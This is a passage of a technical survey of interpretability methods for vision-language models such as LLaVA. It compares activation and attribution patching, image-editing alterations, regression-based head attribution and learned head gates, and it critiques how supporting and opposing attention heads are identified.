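Testing every connection takes a lot of compute, because the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B form 507,904 pairs of an earlier and a later head. Testing the later head's queries, keys and values separately would triple the number of connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a search that needs fewer tests. It starts at the output, finds the connections into it that matter, and then looks only at the components on the other end of those connections. Each test still takes one forward pass, meaning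 one run of the model from input to output.

Zhang and Nanda tried to use activation patching to recover the known set of heads for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, but it missed several important ones. They suggest that a full reconstruction needs both path patching and careful inspection by hand.

Attribution patching saves time by estimating the effects instead of measuring them. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score would change with each number in a head's output. For restoring, the estimate is

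$$S\big(\tilde q;\, z^h(q)\big) - S(\tilde q) \;\approx\; \big(z^h(q) - z^h(\tilde q)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial z^h}\Big|_{\tilde q}$$

A single backward pass gives the gradients for all heads at once, so the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

| Method | Tests in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Passes per pair of images |
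|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, whole heads | 1,024 heads | 1,026 forward |
| Activation patching, each token separately | 1,024 heads at about 600 positions | about 614,000 forward |
| Path patching, all pairs of heads | 507,904 connections | about 508,000 forward |
| Attribution patching | 1,024 heads | 2 forward, 1 backward |

The attribution patching estimate is accurate only if the score changes almost linearly between the head's two outputs. Suppose the score is the probability of the right answer. In the altered run, the logit difference is −4, which gives a probability of 0.018, and restoring a head would raise the difference by 6. The probability would then rise to 0.88, a gain of 0.86. But the gradient at the starting point is only 0.018, so the estimated gain is 6 × 0.018, or about 0.11. Using the logit difference as the score removes this error. The attention softmax and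 MLP blocks between the head and the output still introduce errors, so it makes sense to use attribution patching to pick candidates and then measure them with real swaps.

### Noise as the alteration

All these methods depend on the altered image, which early work produced with noise. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, built the first tool of this kind for BLIP and tested it on questions about colour. They multiplied the encoded image, a set of 577 vectors, by random noise with a mean of 1, leaving the pixels unchanged. After trying standard deviations from 0.1 to 30, they chose 5, which was enough to damage the answer without making recovery impossible. With these values, about 42% of the random numbers are negative, so the noise often flips the sign of a feature as well as rescaling it.

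Palit and colleagues then restored the original vector at one token and one layer at a time, and divided the gain in the right answer's probability by the total loss in probability. Averaged over 200 examples, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the answer decoder had large effects. They suggested that BLIP might not use the image until the end, or that the last layers might override weaker effects from earlier ones.

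Golovanevsky and colleagues offer a third explanation, that noise produces misleading results. When they repeated the experiment on BLIP with pairs of real photographs, the middle layers mattered too. They base their case partly on the new result's agreement with earlier research on text models and with their own results from altering the question. Agreement with expectations is weak evidence about BLIP, because BLIP might differ from a text model.

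Zhang and Nanda found better evidence that noise can mislead when they studied GPT-2 small. Some late heads normally give 58% of their attention to the name they should copy. After noise, they give that name only 26% and the wrong name 21%. Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that direct these late heads. This fully restored the logit difference when they had altered the sentence by swapping names, but only 49% of it when they had used noise. The noise had evidently disturbed more than the information it was supposed to remove, so restoring the right heads wasn't enough.

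### Matched photographs

NOTICE, the method of Golovanevsky and colleagues, replaces noise with a second photograph that differs in one known property. They call these semantic image pairs and build them from three labelled collections:

- **SVO-Probes** labels photographs with a subject, a verb and an object. A puppy lying on grass can pair with a goat lying on grass.
- **MIT-States** labels objects with their condition, so a modern building can pair with an ancient one.
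- **Facial Expressions** contains small black-and-white photographs of faces, so a happy face can pair with an angry one.

The question offers both answers, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?", which makes the logit difference easy to define. Golovanevsky and colleagues used 500 examples for each collection, and the right answer was listed first in half of them.

The pairs still differ in more than the labelled property. The photographs of the goat and the puppy have different grass, light and camera angles. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders recognize objects regardless of such details. That is a reasonable defence for questions about what an object is, but it is weaker for questions about location, because a head that tracks position would respond to the goat's different place in the frame even if the experiment is about animals.

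They also kept only questions that BLIP answered correctly, so their examples are unusually easy for the model. BLIP got only 16% of the SVO-Probes questions right under strict scoring, which required the exact word form.

They also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint part of a photograph, for instance to put a man on a chair instead of on sand. The results for BLIP's layers closely resembled those from matched photographs, although the generator sometimes added flaws such as extra fingers.

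Even with good image pairs, patching at the wrong token position can make important heads look unimportant. When Golovanevsky and colleagues restored heads in LLaVA at the token for the right answer in the question, the largest average change in the logit difference was 0.016. At the marker that opens the model's reply, it was as high as 0.4. They found the heads they call universal, meaning heads that matter across tasks, only when patching at this marker.

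### Local edits in V-SEAM

Wang and colleagues wanted to change one thing in a photograph and leave everything else as it was. V-SEAM does this in five steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, rewrites the question by changing one element. "Is the chair made of wood?" becomes "Is the chair made of metal?" Ten handwritten examples show it what to do. The researchers checked the results and dropped under 1%, such as those that treated "bright" as a colour.
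2. A bounding box from the dataset or an object detector locates the part of the photograph to change.
3. SAM, a segmentation tool, traces the exact outline of that region.
4. PowerPaint, an image editor, repaints the region according to the new question. The researchers inspected the edited images and dropped about 10%, because the edit had failed or had spilled outside the region.
5. They keep an example only if the model gives the right answer for the original image and a different answer for the edited one.

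The printed examples do not make clear what instruction was used to edit an image when the original answer was "no". If the original answer is "yes", the rewritten question describes a new scene, such as a metal chair, but if it is "no", the rewritten question describes the scene as it already is. For a photograph of a cat, "Is there a dog in this picture?" becomes "Is there a cat in this picture?", so an edit based on the rewritten question would change nothing. Yet several of the edited images that Wang and colleagues show turn a "no" into a "yes", so these edits must have followed some other instruction.

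Step 5 is useful because a swap can't restore an answer that never changed. It guarantees only that the answer flipped, although Wang and colleagues say that it makes the observed effect "both significant and meaningful". As with accuracy, a tiny change in probability can pass this test while a much larger one fails. The test also selects different images for each model, so a difference between LLaVA and InstructBLIP could partly come from the images. Schaumlöffel and colleagues avoided this by using only images that passed for all of their models.

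"Wrong" also has an unusual meaning here, because the model hasn't made a mistake. If the edit turns a wooden chair into a metal one, "no" is the correct answer for the new image. The experiment measures how strongly restoring a head's original output shifts the model back toward the old answer, which is a reasonable thing to measure.

### How similar the edited image stays

To show that their edits are less disruptive, Wang and colleagues compared image features before and after each type of alteration. They used CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA, to summarize each whole image as one vector. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. These are the averages for three kinds of question:

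| Alteration | Colour | Indoor objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-SEAM's local edit | 0.917 | 0.897 | 0.854 |
| Gaussian noise, intensity 10 | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.792 |
| Gaussian noise, intensity 50 | 0.503 | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Masking a region | 0.601 | 0.682 | 0.421 |
| Redrawing the whole image by diffusion | 0.689 | 0.621 | 0.559 |

The local edits score highest in every column, but weak noise comes close. A high score doesn't mean an edit is useful, since an unchanged photograph would score 1. The measure can't show that the shirt's colour changed or that nothing else did. A single vector for the whole image may miss small side effects that could affect LLaVA, which uses a separate vector for each of 576 patches.

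The comparison also leaves out the most relevant alternatives. The diffusion method in the table redraws the entire image, whereas Golovanevsky and colleagues repainted only part of it, and the table doesn't include their matched photographs. Wang and colleagues also don't report whether the different alterations lead to different patching results, which is what matters for interpreting a model.

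A more direct check is to ask the model about parts of the edited image that shouldn't have changed and see whether its answers stay the same. Another is to make an equally large edit to an irrelevant region, such as recolouring a car when the question is about a shirt. If swapping a head's output between the original and this control image has the same effect as with the real edit, the head is responding to the editing rather than to the shirt's colour.

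### What the edits reveal about layers

Wang and colleagues used their edited images to restore the outputs of whole attention layers and MLP blocks, and measured how much each restoration raised the logit of the original answer. They restored outputs separately at the image tokens and the question tokens, and inferred three stages in both models: layers 0 to 5 process the image, layers 6 to 15 connect it with the question, and later layers concentrate on the text to produce an answer.

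Part of this pattern follows from the design of LLaVA. Image tokens come before the question and can't attend to it, so the model can only combine the two at the text positions. Once information from the altered image has reached those positions, restoring the image tokens no longer helps. The results therefore indicate roughly when the text positions have received the image information needed for the answer. Text matters over more layers than the image does, but the answer has to pass through the text positions to the end of the model in any case. The longer text stage therefore doesn't show that the models use more of their stored knowledge for text, which is what Wang and colleagues conclude from it.

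Wang and colleagues place the connection between image and text mostly in layers 5 to 10 for questions about objects and in layers 9 to 15 for questions about attributes and relationships. This fits the idea that a model identifies an object before it works out the object's colour or position. However, some of the difference could come from the wording of the questions or from the edits, which also vary by category. Replacing a whole object is a different kind of change from recolouring it, and the similarity scores are lower for actions than for colours.

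At the last token, the attention layer with the largest effect comes before the most important MLP block:

| Model | Most influential attention layer | Most influential MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16 | 18 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 13 | 23 |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that attention retrieves relevant information and MLP blocks then turn it into a decision. Attention comes first in both models, but by only two layers in LLaVA. Each layer's effect also combines 32 heads, so a layer could look unimportant because its supporting and opposing heads cancel out.

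### The head lists don't use the edited images

The image edits are the most distinctive part of V-SEAM, but they provide no evidence for its central claim that supporting heads differ between categories and opposing heads are shared. Wang and colleagues find these heads, which they call positive and negative, by ablation on the original, unedited photographs. In an appendix, they mention activation patching alongside ablation as a source of the head scores, but the equations that define the lists of heads use ablation alone.

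Wang and colleagues give two reasons for not patching individual heads. The first is the compute needed to test every head at every token. That would take hundreds of thousands of runs per image, but swapping a head's output at all tokens together takes only one run per head, the same as their ablation. The second is that patching is better at finding helpful components and may miss harmful ones. But results from Zhang and Nanda suggest that this weakness comes from using probability as the measure rather than from patching itself.

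Testing each head with the edited images would be computationally feasible. With 50 pairs for each of the seven kinds of question, it would take about 359,000 runs, less than 3% of the number needed to ablate every head on all 12,647 questions. The test could show whether a head that supports answers about colour responds when only the colour changes.

The same experiment could test whether the opposing heads respond to the content of the image. L31.H11, for example, is on all seven negative lists for LLaVA. If swapping its output has no effect, the head probably pushes against the right answer in the same way whatever the edited region contains, which would explain why it appears on the lists for objects, attributes and relationships alike. If the swap does have an effect, the head is responding to the content of the image, and its presence on all seven lists would need a different explanation.

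## Estimating the contributions of many heads at once

Ablation and patching test one head while the rest of the model keeps working. This gives misleading results if two heads do the same job, or if later parts of the model make up for a missing head. To address this, researchers have removed heads in random combinations or fitted a setting for every head at once.

### Two heads that do the same job

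Suppose heads A and B both carry the signal "dog" to the last position, and a later MLP block gives "yes" a score of 1 if it receives the signal from at least one of them.

| Heads left in place | Score of "yes" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Both heads get an ablation score of 0, the same as a head that has nothing to do with dogs, even though ablating both lowers the score of "yes" from 1 to 0. If *a* and *b* are 1 for an intact head and 0 for an ablated one, the score of "yes" is $a + b - ab$. The product $ab$ is an interaction, because the effect of one head depends on whether the other is intact.

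Something similar happens in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, where three heads do most of the copying of the right name to the last position. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight "backup" heads meanwhile tripled their combined direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

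Important heads can look irrelevant when tested alone. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured ten heads from this task singly and in pairs. L9.H9, L10.H0 and L4.H11 had little measured effect on their own but contributed in pairs. L9.H9 and L10.H0 are two of the three main name-copying heads.

Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so these backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. The evidence beyond this task is weaker. Across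 twelve further tests, the growth in a head's effect had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with a direct measurement of how much the head repaired.

Redundancy among heads could make Wang and colleagues' lists for different kinds of question overlap less than the sets of heads the model actually uses. If 30 heads were equally useful for questions about objects and questions about colours, and chance decided which ten appeared on each list, the two lists would share only about three heads, even though the model used the same 30 for both.

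### Where self-repair comes from

McGrath and colleagues use a small example to show why a zero effect is hard to interpret. An early component writes *x*, which normally equals the input *u*, and a later component adds $f(x,u)$ to it:

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

If $f = -x$, the later component always erases what the early one wrote, and $y$ is always 0. If $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, the later component acts only when the early one fails, and $y$ is always $u$. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, even though the early component never influences the output under erasure and normally supplies all of it under self-repair.

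*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* traced part of self-repair to the rescaling of the final vector. If removing a head makes this vector 10% shorter, the rescaling makes every remaining contribution about 11% larger. Another part came from a few MLP neurons in late layers that normally counteract a head and stop when it is removed. Self-repair was noisy, and a single explanation seemed unlikely.

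Later results suggest that rescaling is sometimes a minor cause. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling factors at their original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have one main explanation, and that no repair takes place. They studied four text models that judge whether a statement is true or false, a task close in form to a yes/no question about an image. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they moved their activations step by step from the normal value toward the value for a matching statement with the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later unit *r* to the right verdict followed a straight line:

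$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 halfway and −1 when the core neurons have their opposite values. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. In an invented example, a counterweight with $\text{own}_r$ of 0.2 and $\gamma_r$ of −0.5 contributes −0.3 in the normal run, 0.2 at the halfway point and 0.7 at full reversal. It would look like an opposing component in an ordinary ablation and like a backup once the core neurons fail, although it follows the same rule in both cases.

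Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three values of $\lambda$. The lines also predicted intermediate values that they had held back, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This counts against the idea that the units switch on only after damage. However, they selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and most of their evidence comes from a single task. On GPT-2's name-completion task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

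This kind of opposition also occurs between whole layers, even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of text models. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. One of the five families is Qwen2, which supplies the language model in Qwen2-VL. Vision-language models may well have inherited the behaviour, but that needs a direct test.

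### Random combinations and a linear regression

Kim and colleagues suspected that ablating single heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B had such small effects because other heads compensated. But the effects would also be small if a hundred heads each contributed 1% independently. In either case, ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find the heads that matter.

Their alternative, head attribution, estimates all contributions together. It has four steps for each image:

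1. Choose 75% of the heads at random and block the image information in them, using the same average image as in the single-head tests. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this leaves 256 of the 1,024 heads able to read the image.
2. Record the logit of the right answer, scaled as before from 0 (every head blocked) to 1 (none blocked).
3. Repeat this 10,000 times with different random choices.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the logit from the list of intact heads.

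The regression is

$$\hat\pi(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h$$

where $x_h$ is 1 if head *h* is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and *b* is a constant. The coefficient $\theta_h$ is the estimated contribution of head *h*. Kim and colleagues used 80% of the runs to fit the model and the rest to test it. With about 8,000 runs for 1,024 coefficients, they chose elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and can set weak ones to exactly zero.

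They applied this to ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen2-VL families, using 200 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Each photograph had one main object that the model had named correctly. On the held-out runs, the average $R^2$ ranged from 0.77 for InternVL2.5-8B to 0.92 for InternVL2.5-1B, and was 0.82 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A simple sum therefore predicts the logit well for combinations of heads that were not used in the fit.

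The coefficients also barely change when the question is reworded. Kim and colleagues tried nine rewordings, and the resulting coefficients had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original ones. All the versions asked for the main object, so this shows stability only for that task.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Kim and colleagues tested the ranking directly using two measures, because a good fit doesn't prove that the heads with the largest coefficients are the ones the model needs. Faithfulness is the logit when only the selected heads can read the image, and should be close to 1. Completeness is the logit when all heads except the selected ones can read it, and should be close to 0.

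In the example with duplicate heads, selecting A alone gives perfect faithfulness, because A is enough to produce the answer. But the selection fails on completeness, because B can still produce the answer without A. Only selecting both heads passes both tests.

Kim and colleagues counted how many heads each method had to select to reach a faithfulness above 0.8 or a completeness below 0.2. Head attribution needed fewer heads than selecting them at random, by attention to the image, or by single-head ablation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this also held for all the other thresholds they tried.

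In all cases, completeness required many more heads than faithfulness, and the gap tended to widen in larger models. This is good evidence of redundancy. If the answer depended mainly on heads that work only in combination, completeness would require far fewer heads than faithfulness, because removing just one would prevent the model from producing the answer.

Gong and colleagues use "completeness" for a different test. They remove the same main heads from the full model and from a proposed circuit, and compare how much the logit difference changes in each. For a circuit without the backup heads, the two changes differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads that their method ranked highest reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50. A circuit can therefore explain the intact model well and still fail to predict the effect of removing heads.

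### What a linear model leaves out

A linear model has no term for interactions, so it spreads their effects over the individual coefficients. How it spreads them depends on how many heads are removed in each run. The table compares three invented pairs of heads. The second column gives the fall in the score when only that head is removed, and the other two columns give regression coefficients without shrinkage.

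| Pair | Single removal | Coefficient with 75% removed | Coefficient with 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates: $a + b - ab$ | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0.75, B: 0.75 | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 |
| Both needed: $ab$ | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 0.25, B: 0.25 | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 |
| B is a counterweight to A: $2a - ab$ | A: 1, B: −1 | A: 1.75, B: −0.25 | A: 1.5, B: −0.5 |

Removing 75% of the heads usually removes any given head's duplicate or partner, which makes duplicates easy to find but hides heads that work only in combination. Kim and colleagues varied the share removed from 12.5% to 87.5% and found that removing more than half gave the most efficient selections, as one would expect if LLaVA contains many near-duplicates. The best share might be lower for questions about relationships, which may need one head for each object's position.

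A high $R^2$ doesn't rule out strong interactions either. With 75% of heads removed, a linear model of the duplicate pair has an $R^2$ of 0.86, higher than the 0.82 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, even though each head can fully replace the other.

Kim and colleagues do not discuss negative coefficients, which need particular care. A negative $\theta_h$ means that letting head *h* read this image, instead of an average one, lowers the logit of the right answer on average when most other heads are blocked. The head may be bringing in information about a different object, or it may be offsetting heads that support the answer. Some small negative values will be noise. The faithfulness and completeness tests can't distinguish these possibilities, because they add heads from the top of the ranking and stop long before they reach those with negative coefficients.

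Kim and colleagues' design also makes opposing heads harder to find in two ways. It uses only images that the models identified correctly, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for opposing heads among wrong answers. And it blocks the image, which, like patching, misses any head that pushes against the right answer whatever the image shows. Before treating a negative coefficient as evidence of opposition, researchers should check that it stays negative with new random combinations and with a smaller share of heads removed.

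### Attention to the image is a poor guide

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's coefficient and its attention to the image in any of the ten models. In the LLaVA models, many heads in early layers attend strongly to the image and contribute almost nothing to the answer. Picking the heads that attend most strongly to the image would therefore be unreliable, although it would take much less computation, since one normal run provides all the attention weights.

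Attention weights show where a head reads from, but its effect also depends on what it copies and how later layers use the result. The weights also don't show whether the head helps or hurts the prediction. *MM-SHAP* (2022) makes the same point about input words, whose attention weights are never negative, even when a word counts against the prediction.

The result may partly reflect how Kim and colleagues measured attention. They averaged it over all text tokens, about 20 for their prompt, but their experiments show that nearly all the useful image information arrives at a few of them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the most important heads still produced 98% of their logit when only the last token and two pieces of the word "ASSISTANT" before it could receive image information. Attention at those tokens alone might be a better guide. When they gave more weight to the important heads and text tokens,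 attention correlated at 0.70 with the contributions of individual image tokens, but this weighting requires knowing the important heads beforehand.

### Learning a gate for every head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, replace random combinations with optimization. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adjust all the gates together by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. The quantity to minimize is

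$$-\sum_{(q,y)} \log p(y \mid q; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second weakly regularizes each gate through its log-odds, $\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$, clipped to keep this term from dominating. Without the second term, the gate of a head that doesn't affect the answer could take any value.

Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that starting point, they fit them once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates toward 1 and gives $G^+$, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them toward 0 and gives $G^-$. The two results determine each head's role:

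| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

A facilitating head stays on despite the pressure to switch it off, and an interfering head stays off despite the pressure to keep it on. Nam and colleagues switched off the heads with the highest scores in four Llama 3 text models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the probability of the right answer changed in the expected direction. Because they kept the other gates at their fitted values, this does not show that a head would have the same role in the unmodified model. Setting a gate to 0 is also a zero ablation, so it has the problems that Li and Janson found.

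Nam and colleagues ran ten fits with different random seeds for each model and task, and the heads' roles varied a lot between fits. On questions about syntax, between 51% and 59% of heads counted as interfering in at least one fit, but no more than 0.2% did in all ten. Facilitating heads were also unstable on syntax. On mathematics, up to 38% of heads were facilitating in every fit, while at most 1.3% were always interfering. Duplicate heads would explain part of this, because pressure toward 0 switches off one copy at random and leaves the other on. Whether a head interferes in these models therefore depends heavily on which other heads are active, so a list of opposing heads may not be stable.

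A contrastive version of the method fits one set of gates to preserve performance on one version of a task and destroy it on another. Nam and colleagues used it to separate learning from examples from following a written instruction. They tested the gates on turning singular nouns into plurals, a task they had left out of the fit. Accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. In the reverse experiment, accuracy with instructions should have stayed high but fell to 21%. Applied to a vision-language model, the same procedure could test whether one can disable answers about colour without losing answers about objects. So far the method has been used mainly on text models, where *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) applies the same gates to confident errors.

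### Choosing a method

Shapley values, from game theory, are another way to divide credit. A head's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score when heads are added back one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the duplicate pair, A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The values always add up to the total effect, but calculating them exactly for LLaVA-1.5-7B would require $2^{1024}$ combinations of heads, so researchers have to sample or approximate.

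*MM-SHAP* and *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) apply Shapley values to a vision-language model's input image and text tokens, not to its heads. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) approximates Shapley values for heads in text models, but it bases them on how varied the heads' attention patterns are, so they can't show whether a head supports the right answer.

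The costs below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, except for the gates, where Nam and colleagues give a general figure for models with billions of parameters.

| Method | Question it suits | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-head ablation | What happens if this head alone is missing? | Misses duplicates | 1,024 runs per question, plus one normal run |
| Ablation before and after removing a chosen set | Which heads replace this set? | Needs a set to start from | About 2,000 runs per question |
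| Head attribution | How much does each head contribute on this image? | Hides heads that work only in combination | 10,000 runs, or 0.81 GPU hours, per image |
| Learned gates | Which heads together are enough for a whole task? | Roles vary between fits | Minutes per fit, but several fits |
| Sampled Shapley values | How should credit be divided among all heads? | Many samples needed for stable values | Depends on the number of samples |

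Head attribution took Kim and colleagues about 160 GPU hours for 200 images. Running it on all 12,647 of Wang and colleagues' questions would take more than 10,000 GPU hours, but 50 questions of each of the seven kinds would take only about 280. A check that needs less compute would be to remove the ten supporting heads on the colour list together and see which other heads gain importance. If those heads were on the object list, the two kinds of question would have more in common than a comparison of their lists shows.

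## Deciding whether a head helps or hurts

Ranking heads by importance doesn't show which ones help and which hurt. Wang and colleagues look for supporting heads among correct answers and opposing heads among incorrect ones, so a head can count as opposing even if it never favours wrong answers as such.

### Two lists from two sets of questions

Wang and colleagues split the questions of each kind, such as those about colour, into a set $D_{\text{correct}}$ and a set $D_{\text{incorrect}}$ according to the unmodified model's answers. Their equation 7 averages each head's effect on the probability of the right answer over each set separately:

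$$c^h_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{q \in D_{\text{correct}}} \Delta p^h(q) \qquad\quad c^h_{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{incorrect}}|}\sum_{q \in D_{\text{incorrect}}} \Delta p^h(q)$$

The supporting heads are the *K* heads with the most negative $c_{\text{correct}}$, and the opposing heads are the *K* heads with the most positive $c_{\text{incorrect}}$. The published lists use *K* = 10. The rule sets no minimum effect size, so each list has ten heads even if no head opposes the right answer by much.

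The lists of heads that oppose the right answer are also based on far fewer questions. LLaVA answers 96.45% of the 1,070 animal questions correctly, which leaves about 38 for finding these heads. For spatial position, about 432 are left.

When a question has only two possible answers, $-c_{\text{correct}}$ and $c_{\text{incorrect}}$ both measure the average fall in the probability of the answer the model gave. On a correctly answered question, that answer is the right one, and on an incorrectly answered question, the right answer gains whatever probability the given answer loses. This follows from equation 7 as long as "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, though Wang and colleagues don't discuss it. A head that behaves the same way whether the model is right or wrong should therefore rank about equally high on both lists.

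### A head that adds confidence

Suppose a head strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. On a question the model gets right, removing the head lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.80, so the head looks supporting. On a question the model gets wrong, removing the head lowers the probability of the wrong answer from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises that of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.20, so the head looks opposing.

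In both cases the head widens the favoured answer's lead from 1.39 to 2.20 logits. If these effects are large enough, the head will be on both lists, although removing it changes neither answer.

Many heads may add confidence. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured each head's direct effect on the entropy of a GPT-2 model's output, which is low when one word has most of the probability. It found that most heads lower the entropy and make the model more overconfident, while L10.H7, one of the two heads known to hurt name completion, raises it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes individual neurons that affect the output mainly by changing how the final vector is rescaled, with little direct preference for particular words. If most heads in a vision-language model also add confidence, most will have a positive $c_{\text{incorrect}}$, so a positive score alone will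 be weak evidence that a head misleads the model.

However, confidence can't be the whole explanation. Removing heads that only strengthen the favoured answer would leave accuracy unchanged, but when Wang and colleagues removed LLaVA's ten opposing heads for each kind of question, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 88.5%.

### A head that always pushes toward "yes"

Removing a head that pushes toward "yes" can raise accuracy if the model answers "yes" too often. Wang and colleagues balanced the right answers in each set of questions, but this doesn't balance them within the subsets that the model answered correctly and incorrectly.

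Take 1,000 questions, half with the answer "yes", of which a model answers 800 correctly. Removing the head lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.10 on every question. The head's scores then depend on the kind of errors the model makes:

| The 200 errors | $c_{\text{correct}}$ | $c_{\text{incorrect}}$ | The head appears to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong "yes", 100 wrong "no" | 0 | 0 | have no effect |
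| 180 wrong "yes", 20 wrong "no" | −0.02 | +0.08 | support and oppose |
| 20 wrong "yes", 180 wrong "no" | +0.02 | −0.08 | do neither |

In the second row, the 800 correct answers consist of 480 "yes" and 320 "no". Removing the head hurts the "yes" answers and helps the "no" answers, so the average is (320 − 480) × 0.10 / 800 = −0.02. Among the 200 errors, the average is (180 − 20) × 0.10 / 200 = +0.08. In the third row, a head that pushes toward "no" would get the scores −0.02 and +0.08 instead.

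More generally, let *s* be the strength of the push toward "yes" and *B* the number of wrong "yes" answers minus the number of wrong "no" answers. For a balanced set of questions,

$$c_{\text{correct}} = -\frac{sB}{n_{\text{correct}}} \qquad\qquad c_{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{sB}{n_{\text{incorrect}}}$$

where $n_{\text{correct}}$ and $n_{\text{incorrect}}$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The effect on the incorrect answers is larger by the ratio of these numbers. That is a factor of 4 in the example, about 3.5 for LLaVA on spatial position and about 27 on animals.

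A head that pushes toward one answer could easily rank among the top ten opposing heads but not the top ten supporting ones. If the model tended to err toward the same answer for objects, attributes and relationships, the head would also oppose the right answer in all three categories. Wang and colleagues report this pattern for opposing heads. In LLaVA, L29.H11, L30.H11 and L31.H11 are on all seven opposing lists and none of the supporting lists, as one would expect of heads that push toward one answer.

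Checking this explanation would require a breakdown of the errors on the GQA questions, which Wang and colleagues don't give. Other results show that LLaVA-1.5-7B can lean towards either "yes" or "no". In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found that it answered "yes" to 95% of the questions in Winoground, which tests captions that differ only in word order, but to only 42% in MME, a broader collection. "Yes" is the correct answer to half the questions in each.

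The wording of the prompt may also matter. The POPE benchmark asks whether an object is in a picture, and its "popular" part asks about common objects. Chan and colleagues report that LLaVA answered "yes" to 52% of these questions. If half the right answers are "yes", the accuracy and recall that Wang and colleagues report for the same model and questions imply that it answered "yes" to about 41%, and that 82% of its errors were wrong "no" answers. The two groups used different prompts, which could explain the difference. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tested text models on recognizing AI-written text, concludes that the tendency to favour one answer depends on the combination of model and prompt.

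Chan and colleagues also show that the same change can look helpful or harmful depending on which errors the model makes. In LLaVA's last eight layers, they moved all the attention on the tokens before the image to the image and the question. The model answered "yes" less often on every benchmark. Accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.9% on Winoground but fell from 79.0% to 72.8% on MME. The three heads on all the opposing lists are in these eight layers. The experiment shows that attention in late layers can shift the balance between "yes" and "no", but not what those three heads do, because it redirected the attention of entire layers.

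Some individual heads in text models have a fixed preference. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) found a head in Llama-2 7B that favoured the first option in multiple-choice questions, regardless of which option was correct or how the options were ordered. They also compared two heads on a task where the prompt contained one positive and one negative example. L16.H29 attended mostly to the last example, regardless of the right answer. L16.H19 usually attended more to the example with the right label, which was enough to classify 35 of 40 test cases correctly.

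### A head that pushes at random

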